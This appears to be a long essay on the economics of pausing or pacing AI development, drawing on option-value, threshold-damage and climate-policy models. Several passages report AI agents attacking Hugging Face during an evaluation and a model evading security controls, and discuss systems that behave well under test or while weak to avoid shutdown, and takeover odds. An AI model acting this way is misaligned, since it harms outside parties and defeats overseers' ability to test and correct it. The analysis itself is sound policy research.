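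The nuclear power plants Pindyck studies have both kinds of uncertainty, and AI probably does too. He also notes that a company can sometimes commission an engineering study before it builds anything. Safety research on existing models might serve the same purpose for AI.

Both analyses have a serious gap when applied to AI. If Pindyck's company or Roberts and Weitzman's funder stops halfway, it loses only the money it has spent, because an unfinished plant harms nobody else. A powerful AI system could do damage during training or testing, before its developer decides whether to finish it. Roberts and Weitzman's formula also requires each small piece of information to change beliefs only slightly, and their analysis excludes sudden breakthroughs and setbacks.

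### Learning about AI from time or from use

Economists have since built both assumptions about learning into models of AI, with opposite results. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider a planner who decides when each sector of the economy should replace an old technology with a new one. The new technology has some chance, μ, of turning out to have very harmful uses. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back.

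The longer the planner goes without seeing a disaster, the less likely it thinks one is. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a rate λ, so after t years without one, the odds that it is coming are multiplied by e^(−λt). Suppose the planner initially sees a 10 per cent chance that a disaster is coming, and such a disaster would take ten years to arrive on average. After ten years without a disaster, that probability falls to about 4 per cent. The planner therefore introduces the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do least damage, and typically speeds up as confidence grows.

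When a new technology improves faster, it can be best to adopt it more slowly. Suppose the new technology is twice as productive as the old one, a disaster would do damage worth twice the new technology's output, and half of the sectors using it would be unable to switch back. With a discount rate of 5 per cent and old technology that improves by 1 per cent a year, Acemoglu and Lensman's condition implies that a sector should adopt once the estimated probability of disaster is below about 22 per cent if the new technology improves by 2 per cent a year, but below 9 per cent if it improves by 4 per cent. The threshold is lower because future damage grows with the technology's abilities, while a short delay gives up little of the much larger future benefit.

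In this model, the planner learns at the same rate even if no sector adopts the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a simplification and defend it by arguing that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. The assumption is easier to accept for a technology that is available but not yet common than for a system that nobody has built. The technology in their model also improves at a fixed rate whatever the planner decides, so their result supports slower adoption of AI but does not address slower development.

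The economist Joshua Gans (not the Gan who modelled the speed of the AI race) changed the assumption about learning in his 2024 paper, *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. In his model, a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance that the planner discovers this after the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so the planner learns nothing without some adoption.

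Suppose full adoption brings benefits of 100 in each period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 500. A planner who could never learn would adopt AI if the chance of harm was below 20 per cent. If adoption is reversible and the discount factor is 0.9, Gans's planner should adopt everywhere at once as long as the chance is below about 32 per cent, accepting an expected loss in the first period in return for the information. If adoption is irreversible, the planner has to be more careful. Full adoption is then best only below about 12 per cent, and at 20 per cent the planner should start with half of the economy. (These figures follow from the payoffs Gans sets out, because two of the formulas printed in the January 2024 draft contain slips.)

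His assumption about discovery also makes small, safe trials much less attractive, because they are most useful when they reveal far more than their share of the danger. In the running example, a trial of one-tenth of the technology would reveal only a tenth of real dangers and would be worth 48.7, less than going ahead with everything. The best plan, worth 56.7, would be to build about 57 per cent of the technology first. By then, the developer would have committed itself to more than half of the possible loss.

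Gans presents his result as an answer to calls for a pause, but it applies less directly to frontier development. His planner learns when more people use a technology that already exists. A pause on training stronger systems would not prevent this learning, since companies could keep introducing existing models in schools, hospitals and offices, and regulators could watch what happened. Because the capability level would stay the same, this would count as learning by waiting. Gans links fears of catastrophe to AGI and has mainly job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks in mind. Anyone who uses his argument against pacing has to show that the important dangers would stay hidden however widely people used today's systems.

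### Learning in two directions

The Acemoglu–Lensman planner learns only as time passes, and Gans's planner learns mainly through use. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two. Its model can be pictured as a grid, with the level of the technology on one axis and time on the other. Each point represents what someone would know after taking the technology to that level by that date. A higher level or a later date adds information. The developer's path can rise or stay flat but cannot fall, because development is irreversible.

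A developer that reaches a high level quickly will know different things from one that spends years at a low level, and neither necessarily knows more. Even if they pooled their knowledge, they might know less than a developer that had spent years at the high level, because some side effects take time to appear.

Earlier mathematical work on such grids often assumed that information gained over time and information gained at a higher level were independent. Koh and Sanguanmoo let the two depend on each other, because a later discovery can change what an earlier result means. For example, a laboratory might conclude from a test that a model is safe, then learn from a stronger model that such systems can recognise a test and behave well while it lasts. It would then have to reconsider the first result.

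This dependence weakens the claim that researchers learn nothing during a pause. Suppose that building a tenth of the technology reveals no danger at first, but in each later period of study researchers find half of the dangers still hidden.

| After building the first tenth | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Build the rest at once | 50 |
| Study for one period, then decide | 61.7 |
| Study for two periods, then decide | 63.3 |
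| Study for three periods, then decide | 60.8 |

The developer would have learned nothing by pausing before the trial, but the best plan still includes a two-period pause after it. A developer that immediately moves to the next level gives up most of what it could have learned from the previous one. To defeat the case for waiting, a critic therefore has to show both that knowledge comes from building and that it arrives as soon as the system exists.

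### What a speed limit would do

Koh and Sanguanmoo ask how a regulator should control a firm that learns in both ways. Their answer is an adaptive speed limit, which caps the level the technology may reach by each date. The regulator moves the cap as it learns more. The firm pays nothing below the cap and may not go above it. In the example, the cap would start at one-tenth of the technology, and the regulator would raise it after the study period unless the evidence showed danger.

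In the model, the technology is either good or bad for society. The firm is more willing to take risks than society would be, because it keeps a large share of the gains or suffers only a small share of the harm. It also knows at least as much as the regulator, which cannot observe everything the firm has learned. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would develop the technology itself, using only its own information.

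Their first theorem is that no scheme of taxes and limits has a better worst result for society than this speed limit. The worst result is taken over everything the firm might know and how far its interests might differ from society's. If the firm knows nothing extra, the regulator cannot do better than choose the path itself. If the firm knows more, it may choose to stay below the speed limit. The firm is keener on risk than society is, so evidence that makes it hold back gives society even more reason to want it to hold back.

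The second theorem concerns whether a regulator will keep to its own rule. A firm that expects the regulator to give way later may speed up now to make it do so. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, then among schemes with the same guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never want to replace later.

Neither guarantee protects society from the regulator's own ignorance. To set the cap, the regulator needs a starting probability that the technology is bad and a description of how its own evidence will arrive, so the dispute over probabilities remains. The model also has only one firm, whereas real laboratories might race each other to the limit. It assumes the regulator can measure the level of the technology and that a higher level changes society's payoff smoothly.

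Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where the limits should be or who should set them. They show that their results still hold if harms become fixable over time, as long as harms are no easier to fix at higher levels. In that case, a regulator has a further reason to slow the firm down.

The 60- to 90-day waiting periods that Amodei proposed in November resemble this kind of policy, because each pause would come after an advance, when there is a new system to examine. Whether 60 days is long enough is an empirical question, since it depends on how quickly a new model's dangers are discovered.

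### What researchers learned without stronger models, and what they did not

Some of the safety work of 2026 did not depend on building more capable systems. Interpretability researchers worked on existing models and could have continued during a pause. Anthropic also used AI systems as automated alignment researchers, which mitigated ten target failures. This work is evidence against the strong claim that nobody can make progress on safety unless capabilities advance.

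The result is weaker evidence about how much a pause would reveal, because the ten failures were targets and somebody already knew what to look for. It shows that research can reduce known problems, which is one way a delay can be worthwhile, but not what share of unknown dangers the same methods would find. The quasi-option value depends on that share.

The automated researchers also complicate the distinction between waiting and developing. They worked on failures in existing models, but this was possible only because earlier development had produced AI systems that could do research. Researchers would still have these tools if a pause began in 2026, but would not have had them if it had begun several years earlier.

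Other knowledge came from running more capable systems. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and an OpenAI model evaded security controls that September. Weaker models could not have demonstrated the same behavior because they could not act coherently for long enough. Safety researchers had warned for years that capable agents might take harmful steps nobody requested, so people learned more from these events about when this would happen, and in which systems, than about whether it was possible.

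The attack supports the critics' belief that important evidence comes from development, but it also shows how gathering that evidence can cause harm. The agents were in an evaluation, which is meant to find dangers before they affect anyone, yet they harmed a company outside it. In the example, a trial carries only a tenth of the possible loss. An AI evaluation has no such built-in limit, and its safety depends on how well the developer contains the system.

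Researchers could also study the attack without any further increase in capability. They could examine why the agents had acted as they did, look for warning signs that earlier tests had missed, and check whether other models behaved the same way. This work takes time, and a developer that responded by immediately training a stronger model would have a new system to deal with before it understood the existing one.

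### The six-month pause of 2023

The best-known proposal to stop and learn came in March 2023, when more than 1,000 technology researchers and executives signed an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute. They asked every laboratory to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. The signatories included Musk and Acemoglu, who later developed an economic model with Lensman that supports gradual adoption.

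Gans wrote in a June 2024 article for Business and Finance that no discernible pause had followed, but that nobody had yet released a system significantly more powerful than GPT-4. The strongest publicly available systems had therefore stayed at roughly the same level for more than a year, which was close to what the letter had asked for. This was not a true test of a pause, because laboratories could still train stronger models in private and had no duty to spend the time on safety.

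During a real pause, researchers and governments could have learned about the effects of GPT-4 by watching how students and employees used it and testing how much it helped with fraud or cyberattacks. They could also have improved their methods for examining what happens inside a model. Six months would have been short for most of this work, but none of it required a stronger system.

Researchers working during a pause in 2023 could not have observed anything like the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei's judgement that the models of 2023 were too weak to reveal much about alignment is persuasive on this point, although he led a company that a pause would have constrained. If the main danger lay in models acting independently for long periods, the pause would have ended before researchers could observe it.

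The letter's signatories also wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the six months to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Such protocols could have reduced the danger even if nobody had learned anything new about GPT-4. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a safety framework between September 2023 and May 2024, so there was enough time to write rules. But the companies wrote them separately, and the signatories had asked for common rules and independent audits.

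In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo looked back on the letter and called it premature. They argue that more powerful systems had not caused significant harm by then, and that continued scaling had taught people a great deal about benefits and dangers. The attack on Hugging Face a month later makes their claim about harm harder to defend, but it supports their claim that people learn from scaling.

Three years without a disaster would be weak evidence that going ahead was right, because in the example a developer who goes ahead at once does well nine times out of ten, even when waiting would have been the better choice. The decision has to be judged by what people could have known in 2023 and what they could have expected to learn. By that standard, the letter's case for pausing to discover unknown dangers was poor. Its case for pausing to prepare safeguards was better, but it depended on whether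 the laboratories would have used the time to prepare them.

### Does safety research need the next model?

Anthropic has long argued that safety researchers need access to frontier models. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in highly capable systems, and some safety methods may work only with them, for example when one model checks another's reasoning. The automated alignment researchers add a practical reason for access, since a stronger model may also be a better researcher.

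Critics can accept all of this and still support a pause. The frontier is the most capable systems that exist, so if every laboratory stopped, today's models would still be the frontier and researchers would still have access to them. The argument is a reason for a safety laboratory not to fall far behind its rivals, but not for all of them to move forward together. Amodei's own view that researchers still have much to learn from current models supports this reply.

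A laboratory could also use this argument to justify every advance, because the next model may always show something that the current one does not. Companies that earn money from stronger models have an interest in believing the argument. That is a reason to ask for more than a general claim that new models are informative, though it does not make the argument wrong.

Researchers can sometimes avoid the next step by training a small model to deceive or disobey, then testing whether their methods detect it. This lets them practise on a known danger at low risk. But behaviour that researchers train into a model may look different from behaviour that develops unintentionally, so a method that detects the first may miss the second.

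Outsiders can use Fisher and Hanemann's two questions to test a laboratory's claim. The laboratory should say what it cannot learn from existing models and identify the smallest advance that would reveal it. It should also explain how long it will study the new system before going further. If it cannot answer, it is asking to continue on the chance that it will learn something useful.

The case for building a small step may be strong if the step would reveal dangers that research on existing models would miss. Suppose a tenth-size step would reveal every danger. Studying existing models for one period would then be the better plan only if it revealed more than about 91 per cent of real dangers. If the step would reveal half of them, the research would have to reveal more than about 46 per cent. The step needs to be only modestly more informative because it puts little at risk, but this is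 true only if a tenth of the technology carries no more than a tenth of the danger.

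## When the damage comes all at once

A trial that deploys a tenth of the technology is attractive only if it risks about a tenth of the possible loss. Economists make a similar assumption when they set a pollution tax by comparing the benefit of one more tonne of pollution with the harm it does. This method, called marginal reasoning, works when each tonne does about as much harm as the one before. A planner who goes slightly too far then suffers a slightly larger loss, notices it and can stop.

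Threshold damage is small or absent up to some level and very large beyond it. A lake, for example, can absorb fertiliser for decades before its fish die within a few seasons. If frontier AI causes damage of this kind, a developer who moves in small steps might see nothing wrong until a single step does nearly all the harm.

### Two ways a small trial can fail

In the example, the trial was worth 77.9 when damage was proportional to the amount built and the trial revealed every danger. Suppose instead that a dangerous technology does the full damage of 400 as soon as it crosses a threshold.

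If the threshold lies inside the first tenth, the trial can reveal that the technology is dangerous only by causing the disaster it was meant to prevent. The developer risks the whole loss for a tenth of the payoff, so the trial itself is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 400 = −31. Building the rest if the technology proves safe adds 72.9, which makes the plan worth 41.9.

If the threshold lies beyond the first tenth, the trial does no harm and yields 10 whether or not the technology is dangerous. But if a dangerous technology also looks the same as a safe one at this stage, the developer learns nothing and builds the rest. The plan is then worth 10 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 400) = 46.9.

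| Plan | If safe (chance 0.9) | If dangerous (chance 0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go now | 100 | −400 | 50 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then go | 90 | −360 | 45 |
| Trial, proportional damage, full information | 91 | −40 | 77.9 |
| Trial, threshold inside it | 91 | −400 | 41.9 |
| Trial, harmless and uninformative | 91 | −350 | 46.9 |

Both threshold trials are worse than going ahead at once, so the developer can't make the plan worthwhile by guessing where the threshold lies. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere, the trial is worth 46.4.

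However, a harmless trial can be informative, because researchers might find signs of danger in a system too weak to cause a disaster. If they would find such signs in a share q of dangerous cases, the harmless trial is worth 46.9 + 36 × q, which is more than 50 once q exceeds about 9 per cent. The required share is about 11 per cent if the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere, and 31 per cent if there is an even chance that it lies inside the trial. If that chance is above about 80 per cent, even perfect detection would not make the trial better than going ahead, because the disaster would usually come before anyone could use the results.

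A regulator that sets a speed limit faces the same problem. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume a smooth payoff, which may be an average over random outcomes, so an unknown threshold could fit their model if the regulator averages over its possible locations. But the technology in their model is either good or bad, so the model omits what a developer learns about the threshold's location by passing successive levels unharmed.

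### Stopping at the edge of what is known to be safe

*Accounting for global warming risks* (Tsur and Zemel, 1996) considers a planner who does not know what level of greenhouse gases would trigger a disaster. If the planner ignores the threat, the best policy moves the gases towards a single level from any starting point. If the planner takes the threat into account, there is a range of levels at which the planner should stay, by keeping emissions equal to the rate at which nature removes the gases. A planner who starts outside this range should move to its nearer end.

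The earlier illustration, in which the danger level is equally likely to lie at any of the next 40 steps, helps explain why. The laboratory takes the first step because it is worth 15 and has an expected loss of 400/40 = 10. Each safe step rules out one possible location and makes the remaining ones more likely. After 14 safe steps, the next has an expected loss of 400/26, or about 15.4, so the laboratory should stop, having already run a 35 per cent risk of disaster.

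A laboratory that had already reached step 25 unharmed should also stop there, even though it should never have gone so far. It knows those 25 steps are safe, so it has no reason to retreat, but one more step would have an expected loss of about 27. The right stopping point therefore depends on how far the laboratory has already gone.

Where the laboratory stops also depends on whether it believes that a threshold exists. If there is an even chance that none of the 40 steps is dangerous, the expected loss from the next step never reaches 10. The laboratory would take all 40, with an even chance of causing a disaster along the way. People who agree that the damage would come all at once would therefore still disagree about where to stop if they disagreed about the size of the risk.

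The planner's reason to stop does not depend on quasi-option value. Tsur and Zemel explain in *Resource Exploitation, Biodiversity Loss and Ecological Events* that a planner who stops short of the threshold never finds out that the policy was safe. The uncertainty ends only if the disaster happens, and by then it is too late to change course. So someone who expects to learn nothing during a pause can still have a reason to stop developing AI, but the stop has no natural end unless the benefits change or someone finds a way to reduce the danger.

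Tsur and Zemel call these events endogenous because only the planner's actions can trigger them. They contrast these with exogenous events, such as forest fires or disease outbreaks, which can strike at any time. Conserving more of a forest may make a collapse less likely, but no level is completely safe, and a forest that has reached a level unharmed could still suffer a disaster there later.

The threat of a catastrophe justifies restraint only if restraint would make the catastrophe less likely or less harmful. If the planner's choices affect neither its probability nor the damage it does, the planner should ignore it when choosing a policy, however severe it is. If the probability is fixed but the damage is greater when more of the resource remains, the planner should use the resource faster.

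### How much a threshold changes climate policy

In *Watch Your Step*, Lemoine and Traeger (2014) add an unknown temperature threshold to a numerical model of the climate and the economy. The policymaker in the model can learn that a temperature is safe only by reaching it, and cooling the planet after crossing the threshold does not restore the old climate.

The working-paper version, *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2012), treats every temperature between T and M as equally likely to be the threshold, where T is the highest temperature reached so far and M is the highest at which the threshold might lie. The chance of crossing the threshold as the highest temperature rises from T to T′ is therefore (T′ − T)/(M − T).

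In the base case, M is 4.27°C above the temperature in 1900. Another half a degree of warming has about a 15 per cent chance of crossing the threshold if the world has safely reached 1°C, but about 39 per cent if it has safely reached 3°C. As in the laboratory's case, each safe increase makes the next increase of the same size more likely to cross the threshold.

Crossing the threshold either makes the temperature respond more strongly to carbon dioxide or makes oceans and forests absorb less of the gas. In the strongest versions, doubling the carbon dioxide in the air eventually warms the planet by 6°C instead of 3°C, or 75 per cent less carbon moves out of the atmosphere.

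| Possible tipping point | Best carbon tax in 2015, per tonne of carbon dioxide | Peak warming under the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | About $10 | 3.3°C |
| Strongest temperature response | $13.50 | 2.8°C |
| Weakest absorption of carbon | $14 | 3.0°C |

The peaks are for a world that happens never to cross the threshold. If M is only 3°C, the tax rises to as much as $16.50 and warming peaks just above 2.5°C. Lemoine and Traeger also modelled a policymaker with an extreme dislike of poorly understood probabilities. With the middle versions of the two tipping points, this dislike raised the 2015 tax by only another 6 per cent.

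In this model, an unknown threshold led to a higher tax and less warming, but not to an immediate end to emissions. This is partly because the chance of crossing the threshold in any one year is small, and partly because society survives the crossing and can respond by cutting emissions further. A loss of human control over AI might leave nobody able to respond, which would make the case for restraint stronger than it is in the model.

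Lemoine and Traeger also found that the policymaker could stay at the edge of the safe range only if temperature responded immediately to emissions. In that version, the best policy kept temperature constant for most of a century. In the full model, warming lags behind emissions, and holding the temperature at the edge would be too costly. AI has a similar lag, because users keep finding new ways to apply a model after its developer stops improving it. A laboratory that stopped at the last level known to be safe might therefore still cross the threshold.

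The environmental analogy can therefore hold even if damage isn't gradual, but only with a reliable measure of how far development has gone. One degree of warming is the same whoever caused it, whereas two AI models with equal test scores may behave very differently because their developers trained them differently. A safe decade at 1°C of warming is better evidence that the next decade at 1°C will be safe than one model's safe record is that another model will be.

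### When the disaster is already under way

A decade without disaster can give false reassurance. An ice sheet, for example, may take many years to collapse after temperatures reach the level that makes collapse inevitable. Liski and Salanié (2020), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, study a planner who may have crossed such a threshold without knowing it. In their model, disaster follows the crossing after a random delay, so a planner who reached the current level quickly knows less about whether it is safe than one who reached it slowly.

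Suppose a laboratory takes 10 of the 40 steps quickly, and a disaster would follow a crossing after one year on average. Immediately afterwards, there is a 25 per cent chance that a disaster is under way, and the lack of harm so far is not evidence against it. The chance falls to about 11 per cent after a year without a disaster, and to about 4 per cent after two. If the laboratory had instead spread the ten steps evenly over two years and no disaster had occurred, the chance would be about 13 per cent on the day it finished.

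Each month of a pause that passes without damage therefore makes it more likely that the steps already taken were safe, even if researchers run no tests. But this knowledge has little value if nobody can act on it. Liski and Salanié find that when the planner can reduce the damage by retreating, it may be best to retreat first and advance again as confidence returns. If the damage would be the same whatever the planner did, the planner becomes fatalistic and may even speed up to enjoy the benefits while they last.

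A developer might retreat by withdrawing a model or restricting what it can do. This would work only while the developer controlled every copy, and it loses that control once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves.

Tankov (2025) assumes that people are reluctant to cut emissions before a climate tipping point and averse to the physical risks after it, but may not be able to tell whether it has occurred. The best policy in this model alternates between strict and weak periods as the perceived danger rises and falls. An AI policy that tightened after an alarming incident and later relaxed would not necessarily be inconsistent, although commercial pressure could produce the same pattern.

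### Risk per month and risk per step

Slowing down affects some dangers very differently from others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In the terms used for AI pacing, state hazard is the risk added by each month a system exists, and step hazard is the risk added by each advance to a stronger system. The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner similarly separate risk that comes with time from risk that comes with progress.

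Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, turns the distinction into a formula. Let F be the level of capability, which runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at its end. If there are no pauses and safety knowledge does not grow, the cumulative hazard is

H = ∫ h(F) × t′(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF.

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. Here h(F) is the hazard per month of having a system at level F, t′(F) is the months spent per unit of capability, and k(F) is the hazard per unit of capability gained. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Slower development raises t′(F) and therefore the first integral, but it doesn't change the second, which doesn't depend on speed.

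An unknown threshold creates step hazard. The laboratory in the earlier illustration faces a 35 per cent risk from taking 14 steps, whether over a month or ten years. It can lower that risk by taking fewer steps, or by using the time between them to make the next one safer.

Gan represents safety research by multiplying both hazards by e^(−S), where S is the stock of safety knowledge. The table uses invented figures, with a state hazard of 0.01 a month at every level and a step hazard of 0.3 for the whole climb. In the last row, the research protects only against hazards that come after the pause.

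| Path | Months | State hazard | Step hazard | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 12 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 34% |
| Half speed, no new protection | 24 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 42% |
| 12-month pause, no new protection, then full speed | 24 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 42% |
| 12-month pause that halves later hazards, then full speed | 24 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 28% |

The pause adds 0.12 to the cumulative hazard, so it is worthwhile only if research during the pause removes more than about 29 per cent of the 0.42 that comes afterwards. If today's systems are relatively harmless, with a state hazard of 0.001 a month during the pause, research would have to remove only about 3 per cent of the later hazard. This favours pausing before the most dangerous systems exist, as long as research on weaker systems also protects against stronger ones. In Gan's own scenario, three quarters of the hazard falls in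 the last three months of an 18-month takeoff.

The claim that slowing down adds danger also depends on the period over which hazard is counted. Gan's baseline counts it only until the takeoff period ends, assuming the danger ends then too, perhaps because a highly capable AI that is still under control can help align its successors. If the most capable systems would remain dangerous indefinitely, a slower path would mean fewer years with them in any given century. This reason to hurry therefore applies to people who see advanced AI as the solution to the earlier danger, but not to people who see it as the main danger.

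### Losses without a limit

So far the loss has been a known number. If nobody knows how bad the worst outcome could be, the expected loss may not be finite. In the example, a 10 per cent chance of losing 400 adds 40 to the expected loss. If there is also a 5 per cent chance of losing 800, a 2.5 per cent chance of losing 1,600, and so on, each possibility adds another 40 and the total has no limit. If the probability instead fell by three quarters each time the loss doubled, the total would be 80.

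A distribution has a fat tail when the probability of outcomes falls slowly as they become more extreme. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that climate damage may have a fat tail because limited evidence cannot rule out extremely large losses. He also assumed that each further loss hurts people more as they become poorer. Together, these assumptions can make the expected loss indefinitely large, a result he called the dismal theorem. He concluded that this uncertainty could easily matter more than discounting, which usually makes distant climate damage look small.

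Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepted that the choice of probability distribution matters, but found that the theorem holds only under limited conditions and fails for many kinds of uncertainty. One of those conditions is that the loss has no upper limit. The expected loss in the series above is 440 if the largest possible loss is about 400,000, and 840 if it is about 400 million. Both figures are finite, but an analyst has to choose the cap with little evidence to guide the choice. Weitzman (2011) replied that he cared much more about the basic ideas than about the particular mathematics he had used to express them.

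If only the people alive at the time count, human extinction sets a limit on the harm from AI. Some philosophers also count the people who would otherwise have lived later, which makes the loss vastly larger. Anyone who relies on Weitzman's argument to support pacing has to defend a view on who counts, as well as a view on the probabilities.

Delay could also have a fat tail. It might leave us without the more advanced AI that could have stopped a terrible pandemic, or let a hostile government gain permanent control over everyone else. If both going ahead and waiting have an unlimited expected loss, the calculation cannot rank them. Nordhaus (2010) notes that ordinary cost-benefit analysis cannot be used where the dismal theorem holds. Extreme losses therefore favour delay only if there is some reason, other than their size, to think that delay makes them less likely overall.

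### One critical attempt or many warnings

The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known argument for sudden AI damage in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. He argued that developers must succeed the first time they run a system that could kill everyone if its goals were wrong, because nobody would be left to correct a failure. He also expects that methods tested on weaker systems will often fail on such a system, because no weaker system will have been in a position to overpower humanity.

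Yudkowsky's argument combines the two failed trials, since a trial below the threshold reveals too little and a trial above it is fatal. Bostrom had already suggested that a harmless trial might even be misleading, because a system with dangerous goals could behave well while it was weak to keep its developers from correcting it or shutting it down. If every dangerous system passed the same tests as a safe one, good results would leave a 10 per cent chance of danger unchanged.

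The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky later that year. He agreed that the first critical attempt has to succeed, but disagreed that researchers can learn little from earlier experiments and failures. In the example, the harmless trial becomes worthwhile once researchers can detect about one real danger in eleven. His position therefore requires only that weaker systems sometimes show signs of the same problems, even if the final damage would be sudden.

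In 2018, Christiano argued that AI would transform the economy over several years rather than in one sudden jump. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. That would be far faster than any growth on record, but by the time any system could take over, slightly weaker ones would already be in wide use, and people would have seen many of them fail. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect gradual change, but over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. This would give organisations time to notice and correct problems.

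Steady progress in capability can still lead to sudden damage, just as a steady rise in temperature can cause an ice sheet to collapse. Suppose an AI system could seize control only by completing ten separate tasks, each with the same chance of success. A fairly ordinary improvement at each task could then make a very unlikely takeover likely. If the chance of success at each task is 50 per cent, the whole plan succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. At 90 per cent it succeeds about 35 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent about 90 per cent.

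By the same arithmetic, there could also be many warnings. If systems with a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at each task tried to seize control, they would nearly always fail, and people would probably notice. If the systems could judge their chances and waited until they were likely to succeed, there would be no warnings. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether dangerous systems will act before they are capable enough to win, which a forecast of how fast capabilities will grow cannot settle.

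In 2026, during the attack on Hugging Face and the later evasion of OpenAI's security controls, AI systems took unauthorised actions while they were still too weak to cause a global disaster. This is some evidence against the view that AI systems will not visibly misbehave before a catastrophe. The incidents also gave researchers real failures to study.

The incidents are weaker evidence that damage will grow gradually, since even Yudkowsky's view allows for accidents before the critical attempt. Someone might think such incidents had a 90 per cent chance of occurring if AI damage would be gradual and a 50 per cent chance if it would be sudden. If they had started out thinking gradual and sudden damage equally likely, the incidents should make them only about 64 per cent confident that it will be gradual.

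The incidents also do not show where a threshold lies. These particular systems have not caused a catastrophe since, but that is weak evidence about systems with greater abilities or different training. The record includes only failures that someone detected and disclosed, so a system that had successfully hidden its behaviour would not appear in it.

Warnings are also useful only if developers respond to them. Amodei and OpenAI did respond to the incidents of 2026, but a developer might fix only the behaviour that caused an incident. If later systems seemed to misbehave less often, either the safety work had succeeded or the systems had become better at avoiding detection. Researchers would need evidence from inside the models to tell which.

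## When delay is itself costly or irreversible

Arrow and Fisher's planner and the developer in the example can both wait and still go ahead later. Other economists soon questioned whether the prospect of learning always favours holding back. Work on climate change then showed that a cautious policy can also cause irreversible losses.

### When better information is a reason to hold back

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, asked whether people who expect better information should always keep more options open today. His decision-maker acts once, receives a message, such as a forecast, about an uncertain future, and then acts again before learning the truth. Epstein compared cases that begin with the same uncertainty and differ only in how informative the message is.

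In an all-or-nothing choice like the one in the example, expecting better information strengthens the case for waiting, because only a developer that has waited can use that information. Epstein found the same for a planner deciding how much farmland to pave for highways, and for a producer who can order machinery early at a low price or later at a higher one. When they expect better information, the planner paves less and the producer places a smaller early order.

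The answer changes for someone deciding how much to save. Saving looks like the flexible choice because money spent today is gone. Better information about investments is therefore a reason to save more, but it also makes the future look more comfortable, which is a reason to spend more now. In Epstein's model, better information leads people to save more if a standard measure of their risk aversion is below 1, and less if it is above 1.

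Epstein's general test uses J(x, b), the best result a decision-maker can expect after choosing x today with beliefs b about the future. He looks at how much J rises when x rises slightly. If this gain is a convex function of b, meaning its average over two beliefs is at least its value at the belief halfway between them, better information favours a larger x. If it is concave, better information favours a smaller x. If it is neither, the effect can go either way. A laboratory choosing how fast to build, rather than just whether to, therefore can't assume that the prospect of learning favours a slower pace.

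*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a later response to Epstein, finds that the case for flexibility holds more widely than economists had thought. One sufficient condition is that information is worth more to people who have kept more flexibility. In the example, full information is worth 36 to a developer that has waited and nothing to one that has released the technology. It would also be worth nothing to a developer under a permanent ban.

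### Two irreversible choices in climate policy

A government cannot quickly remove excess carbon dioxide from the air, nor can it recover the money it spent on equipment to cut emissions if the climate turns out to be less sensitive than it feared. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, modelled a government that faces both problems and expects to learn more. The prospect of learning gives it reason to emit less today but also to spend less on equipment, so the two effects oppose each other.

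Suppose that cutting emissions costs 40 and prevents damage of 100 if the climate is sensitive, but prevents nothing if it is not. A government that waits to find out saves the 40 if the climate is not sensitive. If the climate is sensitive, cutting emissions later costs the same but prevents only 60 of the damage. Acting now and waiting can therefore each lead to a permanent loss of 40, so the irreversibility of emissions does not settle which is better. The government should act now only if the climate is more likely than not to be sensitive.

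Kolstad's companion study, *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, used a numerical model of the climate and the economy with uncertain damage from warming. Its results suggest that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one. This is relevant to pacing because a temporary measure lets a government act on a danger without committing to the same policy after it knows more.

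Some economists had argued that the prospect of better information justified deeper cuts in emissions straight away. Ulph and Ulph (1997) challenged this in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*. They explain in the working-paper version that they wanted to model uncertain damage, warming that depends on the accumulated stock of gases, and decision-makers who will know more later. Even the simplest model with these features satisfies neither of Epstein's sufficient conditions, so his analysis cannot be used to tell whether learning favours lower emissions. They derived another condition under which learning does favour lower emissions.

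Emitting too much is also less irreversible than clearing a forest, because a government can partly compensate by emitting less later. In models of this kind, past emissions limit its choices only if it would later want negative emissions.

According to Times Higher Education, Alistair Ulph claimed that increasing emissions might even be beneficial. The narrower published result is that the prospect of learning does not by itself justify cutting emissions, though the expected damage from warming still could.

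The amount of uncertainty also matters. In *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Saphores and Carr found no simple effect when uncertainty about the environment is small, because the two kinds of irreversibility work in opposite directions. They found that when uncertainty is large, the government should cut emissions at once.

### How costly a delay can become

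Delaying AI could also cause permanent losses. People might die of diseases that more advanced AI would have cured, or in a pandemic or war that it would have helped prevent. A company or country could lose its lead to a rival. A pause that governments intended to be short might become permanent, and nobody would get the benefits.
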